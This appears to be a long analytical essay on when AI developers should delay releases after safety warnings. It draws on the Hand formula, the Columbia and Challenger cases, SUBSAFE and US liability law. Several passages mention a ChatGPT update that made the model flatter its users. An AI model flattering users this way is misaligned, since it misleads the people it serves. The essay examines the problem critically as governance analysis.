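Even a good test flags some safe models, so a developer that stopped for every warning might never release anything. Launching despite a warning is therefore not necessarily wrong. It depends on how likely and how serious the danger was, and on the drawbacks of waiting or checking again.

### Alarms that are probably false

Suppose 2 per cent of a developer's releases are dangerous, and its test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 releases, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. A flagged release therefore has an 18 in 116 chance of being dangerous, or about 16 per cent.

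An engineer who dismisses a flag as a false alarm will be right more than five times out of six, but the flag still means that the chance of danger has risen almost eightfold, to 16 per cent. Whether to launch depends on what happens if the alarm is true. A 16 per cent risk is probably acceptable if the danger is that a chatbot will be rude to people, but it is unacceptable if the danger is that the chatbot will help somebody make poison gas.

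Developers rarely know these percentages. The share of releases that are dangerous is the hardest to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 0.2 per cent were dangerous, a release flagged by the same test would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Two honest people can therefore agree about how good a test is and still disagree about how likely a flagged release is to be dangerous.

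### What a precaution is worth

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered how careful the owner of a barge should have been. The barge had broken loose and sunk with nobody on board to look after it. Under Hand's rule, which lawyers call the Hand formula, an owner must take a precaution when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the precaution would remove only part of the danger, the formula counts only that part.

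Suppose a dangerous release does 10,000 units of harm. A flagged release has an expected harm of about 1,550 units, so if a month's delay would remove the danger but do 400 units of harm itself, the developer has a duty to delay. An unflagged release is dangerous only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Its expected harm is about 23 units, so the same delay would be excessive. A warning can therefore create a duty to delay.

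The formula is much less helpful when nobody knows the probability. NASA's engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle to be 1,000 times higher than its managers did, so under the formula they could have justified spending 1,000 times as much on preventing it. A manager who wants to launch can also choose a low estimate and present the result as an objective calculation.

Hand's formula also works less well for catastrophes. Hand was dealing with a lost barge and its cargo, which money could replace, but after a disaster that kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation. And if the harm is large enough, the formula requires almost any precaution, even if the probability is a wild guess.

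The formula also ignores who would pay for the precaution and who would be harmed without it. Ford's memo on the Pinto contained a calculation of this kind, and most people find it damning, partly because Ford would keep the savings while drivers took a risk they didn't know about. A developer that skips a precaution worth many times its cost is almost certainly at fault, but one that passes Hand's test may still have treated people unfairly.

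### The value of looking again

Often the best response to a warning is a further check. Suppose a release has a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10,000. A check would find the danger 80 per cent of the time, and engineers could repair it in half of those cases. The check is worth:

0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 80

If it costs 5, it is worth 16 times its price. Yet it would find nothing on 984 launches out of 1,000, so a manager who judged it by its usual result would think it a waste of money. (If it also raised false alarms, the cost of pursuing them would count against it.)

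A check is worth nothing if its result could not change what anyone does. Linda Ham refused pictures of Columbia's wing partly because she thought NASA could not repair any damage they showed. But with these numbers, the check is worth making if a repair would succeed at least about 3 per cent of the time, so Ham would have had to be about 97 per cent sure that nothing could be done to justify refusing on this ground. Admiral Gehman said NASA would have accepted a 10 per cent chance of rescue. At that chance, the check is worth 16, more than three times its cost.

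NASA's managers were wrong to refuse the pictures given what they knew at the time, whether or not the pictures would have saved anyone. They had a better argument if they also doubted that the pictures would show the damage, because with a 20 per cent chance of detection and a 10 per cent chance of rescue, the check is worth only 4. But they had not looked into either chance, and losing a shuttle with seven people on board was surely more than 2,000 times as bad as the cost of a few photographs.

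### Who should have to prove what?

Columbia's engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger before they could get pictures. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) gives a general reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead instead. He argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people may ignore it. He borrows a comparison between emergency rooms and criminal courts from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

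Deciding whether to release a powerful model is more like making a decision in an emergency room, since a needless delay is usually much less bad than a disaster. Fairness is also a reason to put the burden on the developer, which creates the risk, profits from it, and has the test results and the staff to run more tests.

Requiring developers to show that a model is safe could amount to a ban if the standard is too high for anyone to meet. Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk to accept from AI that might threaten the whole human species. To show by trials alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures are rarer than that, a developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure. The developer would therefore need another kind of argument, such as evidence that the model lacks the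 ability to do the harm.

The standard should therefore depend on the stakes, as Biebel holds for the duty to inquire. A developer should need little evidence to release a better spelling checker but a great deal to release a model that might help start a pandemic. Price's principle is also mainly about when to take a risk seriously, and doing that may require only a quick check.

A developer should have to show that a release is safe enough before launching it. Critics who later blame the developer for launching should have to show what it did wrong, although they can fairly hold it against the developer if it withholds the relevant records.

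### "The experts disagreed"

Suppose two equally credible experts examine a flagged model. One puts the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. A manager who can't tell which of them is right should treat the risk as about 5 per cent. Even if the second expert said zero, the manager's figure would hardly change. So when experts disagree, the manager is not free to follow the one who recommends launching.

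However, a large company will always have worried employees, and it can't give each of them a veto. The manager has to judge whose expertise is relevant and whose reasons are good. Before the Challenger disaster this judgment was unusually easy because, as Price points out, the engineers who objected had designed the system they expected to fail. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". NASA's George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the engineers' recommendation.

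Judging when it is wrong to go ahead is harder with AI, because leading scientists disagree about the danger and the most dangerous systems do not exist yet. A developer can reasonably reject a respected scientist's warning if it can explain what is wrong with the argument. Its defence is much weaker if it chose an expert to get the answer it wanted, or relied on someone from the wrong field, as NASA's managers did when they trusted a tile specialist about a part of the wing that was not made of tiles.

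### "Delay costs lives too"

Delay can do serious harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would save a million lives a year, a six-week delay would result in about 115,000 more deaths.

A developer that uses this argument also has to count the lives a delay could save. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, a delay that leads to 115,000 deaths is worth it if it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by more than about 1 in 70,000. A six-week delay is terrible for the patients who needed the cure sooner, but everyone after them still gets it, whereas nobody would recover from such a catastrophe.

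A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time well. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run should also be judged by how well the time is used.

The benefits used to justify a release must also come from that release, not from AI in general. If OpenAI had held back the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to test it for sycophancy, users would have waited a little longer for a slightly different chatbot, and no medical cure would have been delayed.

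### "Somebody worse would do it anyway"

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his essay, describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job.

The argument is stronger if the replacement would do more harm. *The moral problem of worse actors* (Wisor, 2014) describes Talisman, a Canadian oil company with a stake in a Sudanese project. The Sudanese government used its revenue from the project to fight a civil war. Campaigners pressed Talisman to leave, and it sold its stake to an Indian company that cared less about safety and the environment and was harder to influence. The government kept its revenue, and the people living there may have ended up worse off.

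Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic therefore thinks the total risk from all developers is what matters, and that a company can sometimes justify a release by showing that the release adds little to that total. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

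Suppose a careful developer's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 5 per cent chance. If launching the careful developer's model would keep the rival's off the market, it would reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, so it would be strange to blame the developer for launching.

But if both companies launch, and the dangers are independent, the risk rises to about 7 per cent. Wisor limits his argument to cases where only one party can act and excludes cases like arms sales, where each extra seller adds to the harm. AI releases are usually more like arms sales, since Anthropic's models have not stopped OpenAI from releasing its own. A developer in this position has to argue that its presence makes its rivals more careful, which is much harder to show than that it is more careful itself.

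The rival's launch is also uncertain. Even if one launch would prevent the other, the careful developer reduces the risk only if the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to go ahead. Developers can easily overestimate that likelihood, because each sees the others hurrying and may not realise that they are doing so in response to it. Similarly, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about competition between countries to build AI as capable as people, argues that a country has no urgent need to race if its rivals are not planning to build such AI quickly.

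*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable products can all change how competitors behave, so a rival's carelessness is not fixed. A developer that supports rules binding everyone is therefore in a better position to cite careless rivals as a reason to go ahead than one that opposes such rules.

Taken too far, the argument that a rival would do worse would excuse almost anything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Wisor imagines a commander who is about to massacre 1,000 villagers. If he refuses, his deputy will kill the same villagers and break one other person's finger. It would be absurd to say the commander must carry out the massacre to save the finger. The argument has no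 force unless the rival would do much worse.

Wisor also thinks that someone who does a bad thing to keep out a worse actor takes on further duties. They should say openly that it is bad, do it as harmlessly as they can, work for rules that would make it unnecessary, and help compensate the victims. This seems right, and it lets outsiders tell a sincere use of the argument from an excuse. Wisor would doubt a company that signed one such contract after another, each time saying that some unnamed competitor would be worse.

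### Is Anthropic reckless?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of recklessness. It says that Anthropic warns that AI capable of improving itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Price signed it, as did the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) says that people who want AI built as fast as possible also signed it.

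The accusation about the pledges is mostly accurate. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and it stopped making that promise in February 2026. But the word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic explains the change and its reasons at the start of the policy.

The more serious accusation is that Anthropic builds what it warns about. Bernstein, in *Why AI Companies Are Morally More Guilty Than Social Media?*, makes a similar complaint about the whole industry, arguing that Facebook was careless at first and became reckless once it learned what harm it was doing, whereas AI developers were reckless from the start because they already knew the dangers. Knowing the danger removes ignorance as an excuse, but taking a known risk is reckless only if nothing justifies it. Surgeons, for example, warn patients about operations and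 then perform them. The accusation therefore depends on how good Anthropic's reasons are.

Its chief executive set them out again twelve days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that safe practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

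There is some independent evidence for this, since other developers adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. That doesn't prove that Anthropic caused them to, or that the frameworks made anyone safer, and competitors can copy a weaker pledge just as easily. And when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

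Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. This concession matters because, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic is now winning the race that Amodei warns about. The risk from rivals may be a good reason for a careful company to stay close to the front, but it is a much weaker reason to be ahead of everyone.

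Anthropic partly recognises this in its policy. It promises that if it has a model that could automate its research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that outside this case Anthropic will keep pace with competitors even if a release would be unsafe. Anthropic replies in effect that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to. With several competitors close behind, the condition for the promise may never be met.

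Anthropic does better on some of Wisor's duties. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the total risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. It must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety alleges Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. If the allegation is true, Anthropic has helped preserve the conditions it uses as an excuse, and this would be the most damaging of the accusations.

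The statement never addresses the argument that Anthropic's absence would make things worse, so it does not show that the company is reckless. But Anthropic is imposing the risk, so it should have to show that its lead makes the world safer, and anecdotes about recruits are not enough to show that.

### Does luck reduce the blame?

Suppose a developer launches all 116 of the flagged releases in the earlier example. Eighteen do harm and 98 do not, though all had the same warning. Investigators find that the developer ignored a warning before each of the 18 harmful releases, which looks damning.

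Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after something has happened, that it was easier to predict than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to rate the ending it had heard as more likely than people who had heard none did.

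Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result even when we know the odds. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people thought worse of a decision to operate if the patient died, even though they knew the operation's odds of success.

To avoid both mistakes, a critic should try to reconstruct what the developer knew on the day of the decision and what it could easily have found out. Someone judging OpenAI's silence about the Tumbler Ridge killer, for example, should ask how many similar accounts the company's reviewers saw that year and how many of those users hurt anybody.

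A disaster is still evidence about how large the risk was. If a critic thought a launch was equally likely to have a 2 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of disaster, then a disaster makes the higher figure about 91 per cent likely. But the developer did not have this evidence when it decided to launch, so the disaster can't show that the developer should have known the risk was high.

These biases concern mistakes in judging a decision. Philosophers also ask whether the result can properly affect how much blame someone deserves, a problem Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named moral luck. In Nagel's example, a driver who has carelessly neglected his brakes kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver is just as careless, but no child runs in front of him. Most people blame the first driver more, although the two differ only in something neither controlled.

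Imagine two developers that launch equally dangerous models after the same warning, for the same bad reasons. One model helps to kill 100 people and the other harms nobody. The two decisions were equally bad, and a critic who knew everything about them on launch day would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. The developers do differ in what they have to answer for. Those who believe in moral luck are right that only the first is to blame for 100 deaths, and the first also owes compensation to the families.

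There is also a practical reason to blame them equally for the decision. If developers were blamed only for disasters, one that launched a flagged model would escape blame about 84 per cent of the time, and might take each escape as proof that its judgement was sound. Amodei warns against this when he discusses the break-in at Hugging Face, which is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt. He thinks every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

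A developer that took a bad risk is therefore no less to blame for taking it, even if no one was harmed. It has no victims to compensate, but it has the same reasons to change how it makes decisions as it would after a disaster.

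## Which safety practices from other high-risk industries should AI developers follow?

Before the loss of Columbia, NASA's shuttle programme set its own launch dates, managed its own budget and decided when to waive its own safety requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted people with no stake in the schedule to make the safety decisions. OpenAI is organised more like the old shuttle programme, since its chief executive is responsible for the company's products and also decides whether they are safe enough to release.

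### What the Board told NASA to change

The Board's main organisational recommendation was that NASA create an independent technical authority. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

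Managers chose not to class the foam strike of October 2002 as an anomaly. An authority with the power to define anomalies and no launch date to protect might have decided otherwise, which could have changed what happened to Columbia. NASA also controlled waivers poorly. The Board counted 3,233 of them for parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and NASA had left more than a third of these unreviewed for ten years.

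The Board also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff. Safety staff were in the groups that discussed the foam strike during Columbia's flight, but they were "largely silent". The Board blamed their silence on their dependence on the shuttle programme for money and expertise. Finally, it wanted managers to require proof that a flight was safe, whereas Columbia's engineers had been required to prove that it was unsafe.

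A task force had made a related proposal in 2002. NASA and its main contractor both had to certify that a shuttle was ready, and the task force wanted an independent safety body to hold the third of "three keys", so that no shuttle could launch without its consent. The Board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations. It also wanted that body to be able to intervene after launch if something went wrong. For an AI developer, the power to intervene after launch would mean the power to withdraw a model already in use.

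Adding reviewers who can each block a launch helps most when they make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers misses 20 per cent of dangerous launches and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same danger only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if they all rely on the same summary, they will probably miss the same things. During Columbia's flight, a 40-minute briefing on the debris became a three-minute item for the management team, so an extra reviewer at that meeting would have learned no more than anyone else. Each reviewer therefore needs their own engineers. Extra reviewers also cause delays. If each wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe launches, again independently, the three together will block about 27 per cent.

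### Submarines, reactors and rockets

The Board presented three organisations as models. One was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight and able to surface after flooding. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard.

The Navy had evidence of danger before the Thresher sank. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that a shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, but only to the extent that testing would not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggested that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one of them failed and flooded the engine room.

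Under SUBSAFE, three separate offices have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. One manages the construction or repair, one sets the technical requirements, and one audits the work. Each can stop certification until somebody resolves the problem it found, and the official who signs must hear any dissent. The managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement. Experts in the technical office can, but they treat waivers as exceptions and must identify the risk of each one.

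According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time he testified, but it lost only one, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Luck is very unlikely to explain such a large drop, although better submarine design must account for some of it.

SUBSAFE has also had problems with complacency. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people careless and that "standards were beginning to be seen as goals". But the Navy discovered this through its own audits, before it lost a certified submarine. This is good evidence for auditing even an organisation with an excellent record.

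The Board's second model was Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion program under a director who serves for eight years. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (Bowman, 2003) describes how staff track dissents in writing and present both sides of a disagreement to the director in person. They also work out which solutions are technically acceptable before they consider cost and schedule. According to the Board, if nobody dissents, leaders are supposed to look for objections themselves.

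By 2003 the nuclear navy had operated reactors for a total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. A record this long would be unlikely if accidents happened more often than about once in 1,800 reactor-years.

Bowman also warned against leaving safety to a separate department that tries to impose it on everyone else. He thought it should be part of everyone's job. Naval Reactors still has a small safety section, partly to check that other staff are not getting used to danger, so his view need not conflict with the Board's call for an independent safety office. The engineers at Naval Reactors work on safety themselves and are protected from pressure over cost and schedule. An AI developer that set up a safety team and let everyone else stop worrying about safety would not be following this model.

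The third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and confirms in a formal letter that each is ready to launch. The Board reported that 2.9 per cent of the launches the corporation checked failed, against 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups may have flown different rockets and the figures come from a briefing linked to the corporation.

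The Board chose all three organisations partly because their records were good. Other organisations may have had similar rules and worse luck. SUBSAFE provides the best evidence, because one can compare the same navy before and after the reform.

### Did NASA's reforms last?

NASA had already tried to reform its safety organisation after the Challenger disaster, when a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA set up the office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority, and the safety staff still depended on other programmes and centres for money. Government auditors concluded in 1990 that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". A 1999 review and the 2002 task force made similar complaints, so NASA was warned of this weakness at least three times between the two disasters.

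After the loss of Columbia, NASA appointed an outside panel to check its progress on the 15 recommendations the Board wanted carried out before the next launch. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) found that NASA had met 12 of them. NASA had not stopped the tank from shedding debris, toughened the shuttle enough to withstand the impacts, or developed a reliable way to repair damage in orbit.

The score makes the organisational reforms look better than they were, because the Board had required only a detailed plan for them before the next flight. The Return to Flight Task Group reported that some people inside NASA still resisted the new technical authority. NASA also disagreed with the Board that the safety offices at its field centres should report directly to headquarters, and refused to make that change. The Task Group had some sympathy with NASA's position.

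Seven members of the panel were more critical. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) complained that NASA's leaders had turned mandatory requirements into "goals" when they were hard to meet, which taught everyone that nothing was mandatory. At a review in February 2005, a senior manager said that items "don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody objected. The fuel tank project listed its shortcomings in a "Verification Limitations Document" so that it would not need waivers for them. An AI developer that judged its teams by how few exceptions they requested could expect them to list safety shortcomings elsewhere in the same way.

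In *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*, the panel's co-chairman, Richard Covey, pointed out that these were the members' personal views, not those of the whole panel. But he also thought NASA might have made its work harder by promising to carry out every recommendation instead of setting priorities.

The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA would have had about a two in three chance of the same record even if the risk had stayed at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights. In 2006 NASA moved the technical authority into its ordinary engineering departments but kept it outside the programme managers' chain of command. In February 2017 a team began to examine whether the arrangement still met the Board's intent (NASA, 2018).

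More recently, in June 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft temporarily lost full control as it brought two astronauts to the International Space Station. In February 2026 NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, and only then classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", Scientific American reported. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman counted the delay in classifying the flight among NASA's mistakes, but was careful not to equate the flight with Challenger or Columbia. Roberto, who had studied the Columbia disaster with two colleagues, wrote in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner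 Failure* (2026) that Starliner reminded him of it and that he thought many of the same problems had recurred.

Yet NASA handled the danger much better once Starliner had docked. It studied the flight data, ran tests on the ground and brought the spacecraft home without its crew. Caution was easier than it had been with Columbia, because the astronauts could wait on the station for another spacecraft. Still, Columbia's managers had refused even to take photographs. NASA seems to have learned to investigate a known fault, but not to keep its wider ambitions out of engineering decisions.

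### Who can stop a release?

Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give a safety organisation the power to delay or halt a release, and that managers under pressure to ship not be able to overrule it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted part of this.

OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, but only if the directors learn of a problem and step in, whereas a keyholder has to agree beforehand. The company's safety panel can only advise the leaders who appoint it. The director of Naval Reactors serves an eight-year term, and so is much freer than the panel to take unpopular positions.

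Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing. This check would be stronger if it also covered cases where Anthropic judges the danger to be low.

The best evidence for an independent veto comes from submarines. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can hold back a product without one if its leaders agree that the product is not ready. A veto matters when the leaders want to launch, and no AI developer is known to have tested one in that situation.

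OpenAI has made more progress on the burden of proof. The Board would probably have approved of OpenAI's new rule that responders must pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can quickly show the alarm is false.

### Putting objections and arguments in writing

Barkett and colleagues propose that developers record each safety objection, answer it in writing and refer it to someone outside the chain of managers who want to launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both have channels for staff concerns, but neither is known to guarantee a written answer to every safety objection.

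Written answers to objections would make blame easier to assign. If OpenAI's leaders had been required to reply in writing to the testers who felt that the flattering update was slightly off, the public might now know how seriously the leaders took the warning. A manager who has to sign a reply may also think harder before dismissing an objection. The evidence is thin, since Naval Reactors does many other things well and nobody can isolate the effect of its paperwork, but the practice takes so little effort that it is worth adopting anyway. The main difficulty is that a company's lawyers may not want a file of objections that somebody could use against the company in court.

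Full documents also preserve details that slides lose. One slide about the damage to Columbia had a title suggesting that the test data were reassuring. The fact that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests appeared only at the bottom. The Board was surprised that NASA kept sending it slides instead of technical reports.

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program requires evidence for each claim. If the records of a weld are missing, the program does not accept the weld, however skilled the welder was. OpenAI's safeguards reports and Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, but each developer writes and judges its own.

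NASA's experience shows that such documents can contain little evidence of safety. Many of its hazard reports relied on phrases like "based on experience from previous flights", according to the Board. An AI developer could likewise cite experience with its last chatbot to justify releasing a new one. Barkett and colleagues would prevent this by requiring new evidence of safety for each generation of more capable models. They also suggest that before a release, staff should imagine that it has gone badly wrong and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. Neither measure will help much unless somebody has the power to reject a weak argument.

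### Learning from near misses and accidents

NASA recorded shuttle foam strikes in its main problem database only if it had declared them anomalies, which hid how often foam was coming off. It was also slow to classify the Starliner flight, which suggests that it still finds such decisions difficult. AI developers should therefore let somebody outside the product team decide which incidents deserve an investigation.

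The best example of such a review at an AI developer is from July 2026, when a competitor's accident prompted Anthropic to search its test records for accidents of its own. OpenAI has also turned failures during internal use into new tests. These cases show that reviews can find hidden incidents, but they don't show how many accidents reviews prevent.

Airline staff can report near misses anonymously and without fear of blame to a system that studies them for general lessons. Barkett and colleagues want something similar for AI. It would be particularly useful for smaller incidents, which developers have little reason to announce.

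For serious accidents, Barkett and colleagues recommend an investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the airline industry and its regulator and publishes its findings in full. Such an investigator would choose which period to investigate, whereas OpenAI decided which week of the Hugging Face incident METR and Redwood Research could examine.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board showed how valuable independent investigation can be when it ran impact tests that NASA had never done on the front edge of the shuttle's wing. But a good investigation doesn't guarantee reform, as NASA's record after Challenger shows. Developers would also need a body like the Return to Flight Task Group to check whether they had followed the investigators' recommendations, preferably with the power to do more than track compliance.

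### How far does the comparison hold?

An inspector can check a submarine's pipe joint against a written standard, but AI models have no agreed specification of this kind. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, but a rule such as "don't flatter the user" is much harder to check than a pipe joint. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault.

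This makes it harder to copy the Board's technical authority, whose main power is to refuse exceptions to requirements. Those requirements have to be written first, a step NASA tried to skip after the loss of Columbia. According to Crippen and colleagues, engineers who had to guess the requirements produced designs that failed the ones the programme eventually wrote, and tests that did not match real conditions. An AI developer can at least decide before testing which results would stop a release, as OpenAI does for some severe dangers.

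AI safety tests are also immature. Naval Reactors could draw on thousands of reactor-years of operation, while a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had. A safety case often has to combine several uncertain estimates, such as how capable the model is, how often its safeguards fail and how quickly monitoring would catch misuse. If the developer multiplies five such estimates and each could be too low by a factor of two, the actual risk could be 32 times the calculated risk. NASA had a similar problem after the loss of Columbia, when it used five kinds of computer model in sequence to predict damage from debris. Weak tests are a reason to rely more on monitoring and gradual release, and to be modest about what any certificate proves.

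Another reason independent control is more important for AI is that its developers share less of the risk. Submarine designers and the managers who oversee their work routinely go along on sea trials, and may drown if they have been careless. AI developers also use their own models, but most of the people a chatbot could harm, or help someone else harm, work elsewhere and never agreed to the risk. Some of the people who exercise this control should therefore come from outside the company.

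AI developers also release products far more often than NASA launched shuttles, which flew 135 times in 30 years. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks cannot put each update through the equivalent of a submarine certification. It has less need to, because it can usually withdraw a bad update within days, while NASA could not call back a shuttle during launch. But withdrawing an update does not undo harm it has already caused, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that the public has downloaded.

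The sensible compromise is to require outside consent for models with dangerous new abilities and for releases that nobody can reverse, and to use quicker checks for the rest. Developers would be tempted to describe major changes as minor, so the outsiders should decide which releases need their consent. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would probably have counted as minor, so the outsiders should also inspect a sample of minor updates, as the Navy's auditors do with work on submarines.

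## What do the law and developers' own promises require once a danger is known?

No state law on advanced AI requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a model. American law mostly deals with a dangerous release afterwards, when somebody sues, and the outcome then depends heavily on what the company knew.

### What an injured person has to prove

Someone injured by a chatbot can sue its developer for negligence. They must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than it reasonably should have, and that this caused their injury. The developer can be liable if it should have known of the danger, even if it didn't. But internal evidence of the danger makes the case much easier to prove, because a company can hardly argue that a harm was unforeseeable when its own testers foresaw it.

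Evidence that a developer knew of a danger does not help prove that its product caused a harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and if an email showed that managers had read the flags on his account, it would not refute that defence.

A claim for failure to warn is more closely tied to what the company knew. In California, the claimant must show that the danger was substantial, that it was known or knowable from the best science of the time, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the missing warning contributed substantially to the injury. Courts still disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a product, which affects whether claimants can bring this kind of claim.

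Many American courts also expect a seller to warn customers about a serious danger it discovers after the sale, if it can find them and a warning would help. A toaster company may not know who owns its toasters, but a chatbot developer can put a message on every user's screen. Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, argues that OpenAI should at least have told people which messages came from the model that flattered them. This would have been easy, and it is hard to think of a good reason not to do it.

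Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, are much harder to win. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have shown that conscious disregard, or authorised or approved the conduct.

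Ford lost a case under this law over the Pinto. Its senior managers had known about the failed crash tests and gone ahead with the car anyway. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who was severely burned in a Pinto at 13. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the lower figure in 1981.

California's rule about senior staff may help explain why the two sides in the Tumbler Ridge suits disagree sharply about whether Sam Altman was involved. If the rule applies and only junior reviewers made the decision, the families could still win compensation, but punitive damages would be much harder to get. Adding up what different employees knew, as the court did with the Bank of New England, would not satisfy the rule.

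In its suit against OpenAI, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that the company pursued the AI race "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", and it wants Altman to pay personally for "reckless and willful" conduct. Both allegations concern state of mind, so whether Florida can prove them will probably depend on internal documents.

### What directors have to watch

Shareholders can sue a company's directors, on the company's behalf, for failing to oversee it. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware companies, so the standard comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. The shareholders must show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or had one and consciously ignored it. They must prove bad faith, not just carelessness, and the judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation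 law" for a claimant to win on.

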